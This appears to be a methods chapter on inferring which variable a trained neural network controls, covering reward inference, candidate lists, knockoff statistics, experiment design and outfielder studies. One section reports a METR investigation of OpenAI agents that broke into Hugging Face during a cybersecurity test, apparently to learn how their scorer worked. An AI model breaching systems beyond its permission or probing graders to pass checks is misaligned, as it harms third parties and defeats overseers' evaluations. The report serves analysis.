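The weighted-sum version also needs the investigator to supply the quantities. If she gave it only the gap and the speed, each with its own preferred value, it would still return weights, and the only sign that headway was missing would be a poor fit. A more flexible reward, such as a neural network, could represent headway even if she hadn't supplied it, but she would then have to map the reward and look for a ridge, as she did with the value head.

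A single reward fitted to all the runs can also blur two behaviours together, much as the shared value output did with two strengths of gravity. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by clustering the runs before learning rewards. It assigns a new run to a known cluster if the run is close enough to the cluster's centre. It groups the remaining runs into new clusters and learns new rewards and policies for those.

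Teichner and colleagues mention that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a clear boundary between the controller and the thing it controls, which living cells lack. Trained networks have such a boundary, since the policy and the simulator are separate programs. So the method suits networks better than cells, but the investigator still can't treat the reward it returns as the network's own.

### Asking people who watch

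People who watch a network will offer explanations without being asked for formulas. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) showed nine people videos of a simple program learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes, and asked them to think aloud about what was happening in the program's "brain" and why it acted as it did. The viewers made 264 separate statements, of which only 23 were about goals, while 50 were about how the program made decisions and 36 were about what it knew.

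A list of candidates built only from what viewers volunteer would therefore be short. Viewers who saw the videos in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw them whole, so the investigator should use clips. She could also ask a narrower question than Hilpert and colleagues did, such as "If something pushed the car, what would the car put right?"

Some viewers thought the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible. Hilpert and colleagues note that the reward didn't include safety, and take this as a sign that people project their own aims onto a learning program. They may be right, but that isn't a reason to leave the idea off the list. The driving network's reward doesn't include headway either. Falling through a hole ended the attempt with no reward, so the program could easily have learned to keep its distance from holes. The investigator would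 write the idea down as "number of squares to the nearest hole, at least 2" and test it.

In a follow-up, 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. They said more about goals than the earlier viewers had, such as controlling the force and angle of a push, but the researchers had asked them directly about goals and had told them the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand. Their answers show how many secondary aims people will propose once they know the main one, but not whether they would have worked out the main one themselves. None of the viewers of the rubber-band video worked out the main aim, which is discouraging.

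### Asking language models, and telling them what failed

A language model can propose candidates much faster than a room of volunteers, and it can take into account which ones have already failed. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a system that works like this, but it explains what individual parts of a network do, not what the network controls.

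For each part, the language model runs code to observe the part's activity and then proposes a hypothesis. It designs an experiment, such as replacing the part's activations with ones from another input, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If the result refutes it, the model tries again, given the refuted hypothesis, for up to three attempts in total per part.

Khan and colleagues tested four language models on 84 small networks whose inner workings were known because other researchers had trained them to follow known programs. One network, for example, computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The table gives the share of networks whose overall task each model described correctly, with the full system and with one stage removed.

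| Language model | Full system | Without observation | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Testing and feedback helped every model, but only two improved by 10 points or more. The models rarely had trouble coming up with ideas. In a sample of 17 parts, human raters found that the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. The experiments were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best ones, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

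The difference matters more on a network that wasn't purpose-built. Khan and colleagues also used the system on ten parts of Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, that are involved in adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done best on the small networks, described one correctly and got seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Without a fixed procedure, a model may not run any experiment. Claude Code, a general coding agent, ran an experiment of the required kind in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network.

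To adapt this to controlled variables, the investigator would give the language model the logs and ask for candidates, each with a formula, a reference, a time scale and a disturbance. Her own code would apply the disturbance in the simulator and compute the remaining effect, so that the model couldn't skip the experiment or misread its result. She would then return each failure with its numbers, such as "Gap, 20 m: failed at a lead speed of 20 m/s, settled at 40 m", because they give the model much more information than "wrong" would.

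The driving network would be a poor test of this method. Engineers have written a great deal about time headway, and a language model trained on that writing would probably propose headway at once. Success there would be little evidence that the method works on a network that controls something nobody has named. Khan and colleagues similarly left two well-known networks out of their benchmark because the models might have recalled the published explanation.

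### What the OpenAI agents were after

Candidates also come up when investigators have to infer the motive behind an incident from records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) favours the explanation that the agents wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked over the more obvious one, that they wanted to steal the answer keys.

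The two explanations correspond to two candidates, "answers still missing" and "checks that the agent expects its work to fail", each with a reference of 0. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before the attack, so the first variable was already at its reference and they had nothing to correct. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. The second variable was therefore still far from its reference, and information about the scorer could have helped reduce it.

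Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR investigation, makes the same argument in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), where she says that the agents went on coordinating after they had the answers. Because of her role, this isn't independent support. METR also found that OpenAI had never implemented the check. An investigator who listed only the real conditions for passing the test would therefore have missed the candidate that best fits the behaviour.

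The argument against the answer keys is fairly strong, because a system should stop acting on an error once it reaches zero. The case for the scorer is weaker. METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It also couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't rerun the episode under other conditions. To test the second candidate, researchers could start new agents on the same tasks and convince some of them that the scorer compares answers and reads nothing else. If the candidate is right, those agents should submit the answers they have and stop looking for information about the scorer.

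## Cutting the list and choosing disturbances that separate candidates

The investigator may now have several hundred candidates from the reward, the value head, the features and the recorded behaviour, on top of the 95,100 formulas that a program can write out. She can shorten the list in four steps:

1. Merge candidates that move together in every recorded run.
2. Drop those that the network can't sense or can't affect.
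3. Rank the rest.
4. Apply the disturbance on which the remaining candidates disagree most, discard those that fail, and choose the next disturbance in the same way.

Nobody seems to have published this whole procedure for a trained network. The methods for merging candidates and accounting for chance come mainly from genetics, and the rule for choosing a disturbance comes from statisticians and engineers who compare models of chemical processes.

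### Merging and dropping

If two candidates rise and fall together in every run, any test that resembles those runs will give the same result for both. Geneticists have this problem with neighbouring positions on the genome. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) looked for genetic variants linked to Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, among 377,749 variants measured in 4,913 people. They grouped variants connected by chains of correlations above 0.5 and tested one representative of each group, 71,145 in all. Each representative was the variant in its group with the strongest link to the disease in a random fifth of the people.

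The investigator needs a cut-off much higher than 0.5, perhaps 0.99. The gap and the headway are strongly correlated in many runs, so a cut-off of 0.5 would merge these candidates, which she wants to separate. She should also calculate the correlations from runs with pushes and wrong starts, because correlations in settled runs mostly reflect sensor noise.

The investigator can create new situations in the simulator to separate grouped candidates, whereas geneticists can't rearrange people's genomes to separate two neighbouring variants. Merging only postpones her choice, so she should record each group's members and return to them if the representative survives.

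What the network can sense depends on the logged quantities. Suppose that six of the 20, such as road temperature and tyre wear, neither reach the network's readings nor vary with anything that does. By the same rules as before, the other 14 give

$$(14 + 91 \times 4 + 364 \times 16) \times 5 = 31{,}010$$

formulas, about a third of the original list. She should check what the network can affect on whole formulas instead. The network can't affect the lead car's speed, but it can affect the gap divided by the lead car's speed. She can rerun the same situation with full throttle and with full braking, and drop any formula that comes out the same both times.

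She should drop a merged group only if every member fails. For example, the lead car's engine speed might never reach the network, but it could share a group with the lead car's road speed, which the network can work out from the changing gap.

### What luck lets through

At the 1% false-pass rate assumed earlier, 951 of 95,100 useless formulas would pass one test on average, and about 10 of those would also pass a second, independent test. In general, $N$ useless candidates with a false-pass rate of $\alpha$ leave an average of $N\alpha^k$ after $k$ independent tests, so a third test would leave about 0.1. A correct candidate that always passes would be one of about 952 survivors after the first test, one of about 11 after the second, and probably the only one after the third.

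Extra tests can also eliminate the correct candidate. If noise or an overly fast push makes the correct candidate fail one test in ten, it has a 73% chance of passing all three tests in a series of three.

This arithmetic doesn't work for close correlates, because they don't pass by luck. If she moves the lead car 10 m ahead in every test while it is doing 10 m/s, the gap, the headway, the gap minus twice the speed, and the gap divided by the lead car's speed will all return to their old values each time. Their chance of passing is close to 100% instead of 1%, so repeating the test doesn't remove them. A list of formulas that combine the same 20 quantities will contain many such correlates, so 10 survivors is optimistic.

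A correlate can also look like the controlled variable when it is compared with the wrong baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment with moved coins, reports that a network got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A player that stood still would get almost none, so by that baseline the network appears to control its distance to the coin. But a player that ignored coins got 55.50% of them, and the paper suggests that the other 3.63 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and lava. The investigator should therefore compare each candidate with what would happen if the network did nothing and if it controlled a rival candidate.

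### Knockoffs

Candès and colleagues developed a statistical method that deals with luck and correlation together. They object to testing variables one at a time, because an unimportant variable will seem important if it is correlated with an important one. They ask instead whether a variable carries information about the outcome that all the other variables lack. The method works like this:

1. For each variable, make an artificial copy, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other, and with the other variables, as the originals do. Swapping any variable with its knockoff would leave the statistical pattern of the variables unchanged.
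2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. For each variable, subtract the importance of the knockoff in that model from the importance of the original. Call the result $W$.
4. Choose a threshold $t$ and keep the variables with $W$ of at least $t$.

If a variable adds no information, its $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones are at or above $t$. The usual rule takes the smallest $t$ for which

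$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \le -t}{\text{number with } W \ge t} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, meaning the expected share of kept variables that are useless. With $q$ set to 10%, Candès and colleagues made an average of 18 discoveries in the Crohn's data, compared with 9 in the original analysis.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to features from a small language model, Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features, recorded them on 4,096 sentences, and kept 129 at a target of 10%. By the rule above, at most 11 features can have had a $W$ at or below the negative of the threshold.

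The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. Two near-duplicate features, for example, can both fail because neither adds much to the other. Enkhbayar also calls the features with the most negative $W$ misleading, although luck alone produces negative values. The limit on false discoveries is only approximate, because the knockoffs assume that features follow a bell curve, while sparse features are often zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that picking the most active features may miss rare but important ones, and that the method finds associations, not causes.

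The investigator couldn't run this method on her list of formulas, because many of them are exactly the difference between two others. Candès and colleagues point out that all three variables then count as useless, since any two determine the third. She could run it on the 20 logged quantities or on features, with the network's acceleration as the outcome. This would show which of them help to predict the action, but it could easily miss the controlled variable, which had almost no correlation with the action in Kennaway's simulation.

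She can still borrow the idea of counting fakes. For each formula, she could generate a random signal with the same spread and smoothness as the formula has when the actions are frozen, and put both through the same test. If 900 of the 95,100 random signals pass, then about 900 of the real passes are probably luck. She would no longer have to guess the 1%. This method would lack the formal guarantee of knockoffs and wouldn't detect close correlates.

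For closely correlated variables, the genetics literature recommends testing them as a group. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on a genetic study that used knockoffs, explains that nearly identical variables get nearly identical knockoffs, so the method can't distinguish an original from its knockoff. Chu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS*, test whether a group of correlated variables carries information that the other groups lack. Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, limit false discoveries among groups and among single variables at the same time. Similarly, the investigator might be confident that the network controls some combination of gap and speed before she knows which one.

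### Ranking candidates and tests

Candidates can be ranked by how many sources suggested them, but agreement is good evidence only if the sources drew on different situations. A fixed gap would rank very high, since it came from watching one run, from the reward formula, from a map of the value head with the lead car at 10 m/s, and from a feature that she labelled "gap under 20 m". But apart from the reward formula, these sources all drew on situations where the lead car drove at the same speed.

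Another way is to start with the candidates that are quickest to test. This makes sense for the coding agent, where each candidate may need its own disturbance. Breaking a function takes seconds, while checking whether the agent keeps a disk tidy could take hours. In the driving simulator, one push gives a result for every formula, so it's more useful to rank the pushes.

A researcher can rank disturbances by how many candidates she expects each one to eliminate. Suppose 12 equally likely candidates remain, and she works out what each candidate predicts.

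| Disturbance | How many candidates share each prediction | Expected number eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 and 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| C | 4, 4 and 4 | 8 |

Disturbance A has a 1 in 12 chance of eliminating 11 candidates and an 11 in 12 chance of eliminating one, so it eliminates 1.8 on average. Dividing each disturbance's average by the time it takes combines this ranking with the previous one. If C takes twice as long as B, B eliminates more candidates per minute. Candidates that independent sources agree on can also be given a higher starting probability.

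*Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar measure, expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. The paper compares models of how people choose between options with unknown payoffs. Experiments designed with this measure identified the right model more efficiently than the usual designs, both in simulations and with real participants.

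Some models in cognitive science turned out to be indistinguishable under certain conditions, which researchers realised only after many experiments. The investigator can avoid this by first simulating one control loop per candidate, as Marken did for distance and angle, and applying the planned disturbance to each. If the simulated results don't differ, the real experiment won't help her choose between the candidates.

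### Where the predictions differ most

The basic rule for choosing the next experiment is to run it where the predictions of the rival models differ most. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) credits this rule to Hunter and Reiner (1965). The researcher first fits each model to the existing data. For example, a fixed gap of 20 m and a headway of 2 seconds both fit every run behind a lead car doing 10 m/s. Their predicted gaps differ by 10 m if the lead car does 5 m/s, by 20 m at 20 m/s and by 40 m at 30 m/s, so the researcher would test 30 m/s next.

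Box and Hill objected that this ignores uncertainty in the predictions and noise in the measurements. Suppose the settled gap varies by about 1 m between repeated runs at 20 m/s, but by 10 m at 30 m/s, because training included no lead cars that fast. The difference between the candidates' predictions is 20 times the noise at 20 m/s and only 4 times the noise at 30 m/s, so 20 m/s is the better test.

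A rival with adjustable numbers can also be tuned to shrink the difference between its predictions and another candidate's. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes a criterion from 1975 that allows for this by fixing one model and fitting the other to it as closely as possible. The earlier rival formula for the gap, $13.3 + v^2/15$, matches a 2-second headway at both 10 and 20 m/s, so a test at 20 m/s would eliminate the fixed gap but not this formula. At 5 m/s, the formula predicts a gap of 15 m and the 2-second headway predicts 10 m.

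Olofsson and colleagues also discuss a trade-off between experiments that split the models into groups and experiments that distinguish individual models. Some criteria favour the first kind, which may leave the models within each group undistinguished. The investigator can use the first kind while her list is long, but she'll need the second kind to separate the last few candidates.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested candidate goals against each other in networks that navigate mazes. They trained networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, so "distance to the nearest red object" and "distance to the nearest cross" were equal during training. They then put two objects in each maze, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and ran each of 108 networks 100 times per pair. For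 a network trained on red crosses, only 15 of the 276 pairs contain a red object that isn't a cross and a cross that isn't red, so few randomly chosen pairs would test these two candidates directly against each other.

For each network, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. An investigator could therefore probably skip many pairs and still learn most of the preferences.

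Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the network from Langosco and colleagues favoured colour, mostly choosing a yellow gem over a red line. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, so a result from one pair may not hold for other colours and shapes. Networks trained on a second goal also kept some preference for the first, so the investigator should also test goals from earlier training.

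### The driving network, test by test

The investigator starts both cars at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m and runs two tests. In one, she moves the network's car back 10 m without changing its speed. In the other, she instantly raises the lead car's speed from 10 to 20 m/s. After ten seconds, she compares each candidate's value with its value in a rerun where the network's car holds 10 m/s.

The earlier calculations assumed that the network had exact control. More realistically, suppose that it stops correcting once its headway is within 0.1 seconds of 2 seconds. It ends the first test travelling at 10 m/s, 20.5 m behind the lead car, and the second travelling at 20 m/s, 42 m behind.

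| Candidate | Car moved back: expected change | Observed | Remaining effect | Lead car speeds up: expected change | Observed | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | +10 m | +0.5 m | 5% | +100 m | +22 m | 22% |
| Time headway | +1 s | +0.05 s | 5% | +10 s | +0.1 s | 1% |
| Gap − 2 × own speed | +10 m | +0.5 m | 5% | +100 m | +2 m | 2% |
| Gap ÷ lead car's speed | +1 s | +0.05 s | 5% | +4 s | +0.1 s | 2.5% |
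| Speed difference | 0 | 0 | undefined | +10 m/s | 0 | 0% |
| Own speed | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | +10 m/s | undefined |

When she moves the car back, the speed difference is still 0 but the network accelerates, so it can't be controlling the speed difference alone. Her own-speed candidate fails too, because the network changed its speed when nothing else had changed it.

On the second test alone, the speed difference would have ranked first, with a remaining effect of 0%. She should therefore discard candidates that fail any valid test instead of ranking them by their latest score. Olofsson and colleagues describe the same choice between ranking and discarding models. If discarding the models that fit badly leaves none, the list may be missing the true variable, but ranking would still produce a winner.

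The gap has a remaining effect of 5% in the first test, no worse than the headway, and 22% in the second. The second figure depends on when she measures. Without any correction, the gap would grow by 100 m in ten seconds and 600 m in a minute, so the observed 22 m is 22% of the expected change after ten seconds but only 3.7% after a minute. If she had waited a minute and accepted anything under 5%, the gap would have passed, even though it had settled at more than twice its supposed reference. When the expected effect keeps growing, she should also require a candidate to return to within a fixed distance of its reference.

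The start of the second test rules out the gap divided by the lead car's speed as the controlled variable, even though this quantity passes both tests. It drops from 2 seconds to 1 when the lead car jumps to 20 m/s. A network that controlled it would hold back until the gap had doubled, but this one speeds up immediately.

That leaves the headway and the gap minus twice the speed, which are both at their reference values whenever the headway is 2 seconds. She can still compare how strongly the network reacts to an error. Moving the lead car 5 m ahead creates a headway error of 1 second at 5 m/s and 0.25 seconds at 20 m/s, while the other candidate has an error of 5 m at both speeds. If the network accelerates four times as hard at the lower speed, that favours headway. If it accelerates equally hard, that seems to favour the other candidate, but the identity

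$$v\left(\frac{g}{v} - 2\right) = g - 2v$$

shows why this would be weak evidence. A network that controlled headway, and made its corrections proportional to its speed, would behave in exactly the same way. No push to the car can separate these two descriptions, so she should report them as a group.

### Rewriting a candidate that half fails

The gap's remaining effect of 22% falls in the ambiguous middle range. To check whether the network is only slow to correct the gap, she raises the lead car's speed gradually over a minute. The gap still ends near 42 m. She then plots the settled gap against the other logged quantities and finds that it grows with the car's own speed.

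She replaces the candidate's fixed reference of 20 m with one that depends on speed. Twice the speed and $13.3 + v^2/15$ both fit her data. She tests all three versions on the runs she held back, where the lead car drives at 5 m/s. Both cars start at that speed with a gap of 20 m.

The original candidate predicts that the car will stay where it is. The squared-speed version predicts a gap of 15 m, and the version with twice the speed predicts 10 m. The car settles at 10.5 m. Under the twice-the-speed version, the error has shrunk from 10 m to 0.5 m, which is a remaining effect of 5%, and the other two candidates fail. A lead-car speed of 15 m/s would have been a poor choice because the two rewritten versions then predict gaps of 30 m and 28.3 m, a difference barely larger than the network's own tolerance of 1.5 m.

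Each rewrite counts as a new candidate when estimating how many would pass by luck. If a researcher tried 100 useless rewrites on the same fresh runs, one would probably pass at a 1% false-pass rate. This is another reason to generate new runs for each round, and to be wary of successive rewrites that each add an adjustable number.

Sometimes the formula is right but needs a condition. Suppose she breaks ten different functions in the coding agent's project, one per run, and the agent repairs seven. The remaining effect for "number of failing tests" averages 0.3, but it is 0 in the seven repaired runs and 1 in the other three. She finds that the tests for the three unrepaired functions all take more than a minute to run, so she rewrites the candidate as "number of failing tests among those that finish within a minute, with a reference of 0".

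To test the rewritten candidate, she breaks 20 new functions, ten with fast tests and ten with slow ones. If it is right, the remaining effect should be near 0 for the fast group and near 1 for the slow group. If the agent repairs about 70% of both groups, the apparent dependence on test speed was a coincidence.

She should also keep a record of the candidates she has discarded. *Ensoul* (2023), a paper on designing artificial control systems, notes that the test identifies what a system controls during a particular task, not everything it can control. On an empty road, for instance, the driving network has no gap to keep, so "own speed, 18 to 22 m/s" could pass the test there even though it failed behind another car.

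## How the choice of candidates can decide the finding

The investigator ended up with two forms of time headway, which no push can separate, because both were on her list. With a different list, she could have made the same pushes on the same network and named a different variable.

### How a list produces a wrong answer

Suppose she had tested only the three candidates from the reward formula: own speed, gap and acceleration. Own speed and acceleration would have failed, but the gap, at 22% on its worse test, would have passed if she accepted anything under 25%. She would have reported that the network controls the gap, perhaps adding that it does so loosely. Weak control of the gap could produce the same figure, so she would have had no reason to doubt her list. If she had fixed a threshold of 10% before the test, she would have rejected all three candidates and looked for more.

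A long list of candidates can have the same weakness if they all come from the same data. Suppose each of five sources has a 60% chance of supplying the true variable. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one supplies it is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. If all five draw on the same recording, in which the lead car never changes speed, they will tend to miss the variable together, and the chance stays near 60% however many such sources she adds. She may collect thousands of formulas this way and mistakenly think her search was thorough.

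Everyday words can mislead an investigator both when she proposes candidates and when she describes the result. If she thinks of driving in terms of safety, she will readily propose headway and time to collision, but probably not the share of time spent behind the same car. If headway then passes her tests, she may write that the network "keeps a safe distance". Her tests supported a headway of 2 seconds, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. From that speed, a car needs 25 m to stop on a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², and 200 m on ice, braking at 1 m/s². Readers will expect the network to drop back on ice, but a 2-second headway would keep it at 40 m.

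If she stops at the first candidate that passes, her finding depends on the order in which she tests them. When four closely related candidates would all pass her chosen push, a random order gives her a one in four chance of stopping at the right one. Her real chances are worse because people test the obvious quantity first. Here that was the gap, which passed the comparison and both checks on her first attempt.

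### What an outfielder keeps steady

Psychologists have run into these problems while trying to explain how baseball outfielders run to catch fly balls. The candidates mostly concern the ball's image as the fielder sees it. Let $\alpha$ be the angle at which he looks up at the ball, $x$ the horizontal distance between them, and $g_0$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball leaves eye height and returns to it after $T$ seconds, and we ignore air resistance, then

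$$\tan\alpha = \frac{g_0\,t\,(T - t)}{2x}$$

For a fielder who is already standing where the ball will come down, $x$ is the ball's horizontal speed $h$ multiplied by the time left, $T - t$. The formula then reduces to $g_0 t / 2h$, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If the ball is going to land in front of him, the rise slows down, and if it is going to land behind him, the rise speeds up. Researchers have proposed that he keeps one of the following steady:

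| Candidate | Quantity | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Optical acceleration | How quickly the rate of rise changes | 0 |
| Optical velocity | The rate at which the image rises | One fixed rate |
| Linear optical trajectory | The direction in which the image moves across his view | Constant, but different from ball to ball |
| Predicted landing point | His distance from where the ball should come down | 0 |

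Velocity and acceleration are hard to separate, because a fielder who keeps the ball's image rising at a fixed rate also keeps its acceleration at zero. He would pass the test for controlling acceleration even though he was controlling velocity.

Marken built a model fielder that could control optical velocity, optical acceleration or linear trajectory, and reported in his 2001 collection that it behaved most like real fielders when it controlled velocity. *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, an undated demonstration program on his website, compares velocity control with acceleration control. The simulated fielder that controls velocity catches the ball and keeps acceleration near zero as a side effect. The one that controls acceleration keeps it near zero for most of the flight but misses many of the same balls, because the image rises at the wrong rate or speeds up at the beginning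 and end.

The geometry doesn't support so firm a verdict. Suppose a fielder keeps the tangent rising at any constant rate $c$, so that $\tan\alpha = ct$. The formula above then gives

$$x = \frac{g_0\,(T - t)}{2c}$$

which reaches zero exactly when the ball comes down. Perfect control of acceleration therefore ends in a catch, provided that the fielder can run fast enough. The misses must come from how well that particular simulated fielder controlled acceleration. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) simulated a fielder who keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate, as it does when the tangent rises steadily, and who also controls how fast he turns sideways to follow the ball. They report that he takes a path indistinguishable from those of real fielders on the same throws. So the two sides simulated much the same candidate with different controllers and reached opposite conclusions about it.

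### Three studies with three lists

*Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) compared three candidates for what guides a fielder: the ball's optical acceleration, its linear trajectory, and a landing point predicted from a mental model of its flight. According to Brown University, where the study was done, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls in a 40-by-40-foot space. All three candidates predict similar running paths for ordinary balls, so the researchers made some balls fly in physically impossible ways. The players kept tracking the ball and ran forwards or backwards to cancel its optical acceleration.

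This is good evidence against the theory that a fielder works out the landing point early and runs to it. It is much weaker evidence that fielders control acceleration rather than velocity, because a fielder who controlled velocity might well have made the same runs. Velocity control wasn't among the "three major theories" in the university's account, although Marken's comparison had been in print for at least eight years.

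The result changed when the targets became unpredictable and the candidates included velocity. In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose erratic flight affects the three optical candidates differently, and monitored the positions of pursuer and helicopter throughout. They eliminated acceleration. Of the other two candidates, control of velocity best matched where the pursuers ran, while a linear trajectory made up of segments best matched the path of the helicopter's image. They left the choice between these two to further research.

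The team included supporters of both candidates. Marken favours velocity, and Shaffer helped to propose the linear trajectory in 1995. But segments give the linear trajectory extra freedom, because the pursuer can start a new straight line after each sharp turn and each new line adds a direction that the model can adjust.

Later accounts of this study differ depending on who wrote them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014), in *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions*, cite it as showing that the segmented linear trajectory accounted very well for the pursuit, and don't mention in that passage that velocity matched the running better. McBeath was the lead author of the 1995 paper that proposed the linear trajectory. In their own experiment, 11 volunteers caught balls thrown in front of a wall of moving dots. The dots bent the running paths in the direction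 they had predicted from the linear trajectory. This supports the idea that fielders judge the ball's movement against the background, but it could favour the linear trajectory over acceleration only if the two predict different bends.

### A constant that nobody had varied

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, revived prediction in a form that resists the earlier objection. Their fielder never commits to an early guess. He keeps re-estimating the time left before the ball comes down, which for a ball of diameter $s$ is

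$$T_c = \frac{2\,s\,\dot\alpha}{g_0\,\theta\cos\alpha}$$

where $\dot\alpha$ is the rate at which the viewing angle rises and $\theta$ is the angle that the ball's width takes up in his view. He also estimates how far away the landing point is, and divides the distance by the time to get the speed he needs.

Gravity is part of this formula, but it is almost the same on every playing field, so ordinary fly balls can't be used to test its role. Similarly, Marken could not have detected the effect of the separation between target and cursor if he had never changed it. Aguado and López-Moliner made simulated gravity 10% stronger or weaker in a headset. Eleven people moved towards the landing points of virtual balls, which started 40 m away and landed 3 m from where the person stood.

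The paths changed with gravity in a way that a model controlling acceleration and sideways bearing couldn't reproduce, even with extra free parameters. The predictive model accounted for about 98% of the variance in people's speed both sideways and in depth, compared with 94% and 96% for the acceleration model.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the predictive model includes a weight for how far people assume normal gravity whatever the headset shows. The model fitted the paths best with a weight of 0.19, but people's guesses about when the ball would land implied a weight of about 0.5. If gravity is 10% stronger, those weights make the time left seem 1.8% and 4.8% too long, respectively. Second, the task was not quite the same as catching, because the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and nobody learned how close they had come.

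Aguado and López-Moliner see no conflict with Fink and colleagues, because under normal gravity their model and acceleration cancellation make nearly indistinguishable predictions. But some of the balls in the earlier study followed physically impossible paths, so confirming that there is no conflict would require simulating the predictive model on those paths.

| Study | Target | Candidates compared | Best match |
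|---|---|---|---|
| Marken | Fly balls | Velocity, acceleration, linear trajectory | Velocity |
| Fink and colleagues | Virtual balls, some on impossible flights | Acceleration, linear trajectory, predicted landing point | Acceleration |
| Shaffer and colleagues | Toy helicopters | Velocity, acceleration, linear trajectory in segments | Velocity for the running, linear trajectory for the image |
| Aguado and López-Moliner | Virtual balls under three strengths of gravity | Acceleration with sideways bearing, updated prediction | Updated prediction |

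Acceleration outperformed the linear trajectory and an early prediction in one study. It lost in both studies that included velocity as a candidate, and in the fourth it lost to a prediction that uses gravity. The studies also differed in their targets and participants, so the choice of candidates doesn't fully explain the different results, but none of the four compared all the candidates.

### Measuring the action that the winner leaves unexplained

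The investigator can check the winner by simulating a controller for it, as Marken did for distance and angle, and comparing its actions with the network's in the same situations. The unexplained action is

$$U = \frac{\text{mean squared difference between the two actions}}{\text{variance of the network's action}}$$

and it is 0 when the controller reproduces everything the network does.

A wrong candidate can score a perfect 0. In the cruise-control version of the driving network, the acceleration is $0.5(g - 2v) + 0.5(u - v)$, where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $u$ the lead car's speed. Suppose the investigator wrongly believes that the network holds a 20 m gap. She fits a controller and gets $0.5(g - 20) + 1.5(u - v)$. Whenever the lead car is doing 10 m/s, both formulas equal $0.5g - 1.5v + 5$, so the network and the controller agree exactly at every gap and own-car speed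 she tests. When the lead car is doing 20 m/s, they always differ by 10 m/s². She should therefore compute $U$ on lead-car speeds that she didn't use for fitting.

Low values of $U$ are also easier to get than they seem, because controllers for different variables act alike when they cancel the same disturbance. Aguado and López-Moliner's model outperformed an acceleration model that left only 4 to 6% of the variance in people's speed unexplained. The investigator should therefore compare $U$ with the scores of rival controllers and with the lowest possible score.

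She can measure that lowest score precisely because a network, unlike a person, can repeat a run exactly. If the network always chooses its most probable action and the simulator repeats the same sensor noise, the lowest possible $U$ is 0. A $U$ consistently above 0 then means that she has the wrong variable or the wrong controller for it, for instance one without the network's tolerance of 0.1 seconds. If the network draws its actions at random, the lowest score is the difference between two runs under the same conditions.

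Behavior that a candidate variable leaves unexplained may also come from a separate decision. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that cancelling optical acceleration explains how a fielder runs but not whether he can reach the ball. They found that people don't judge this by optical acceleration. A driving network might likewise control headway to the car it follows but choose that car by some other rule.

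### Decoys

A decoy is a candidate that the investigator knows is wrong and tests along with the others. The random signals suggested earlier are decoys that show how many formulas pass by luck. To learn how many pass because they are correlated with the true variable, she needs systems she knows are controlling something else.

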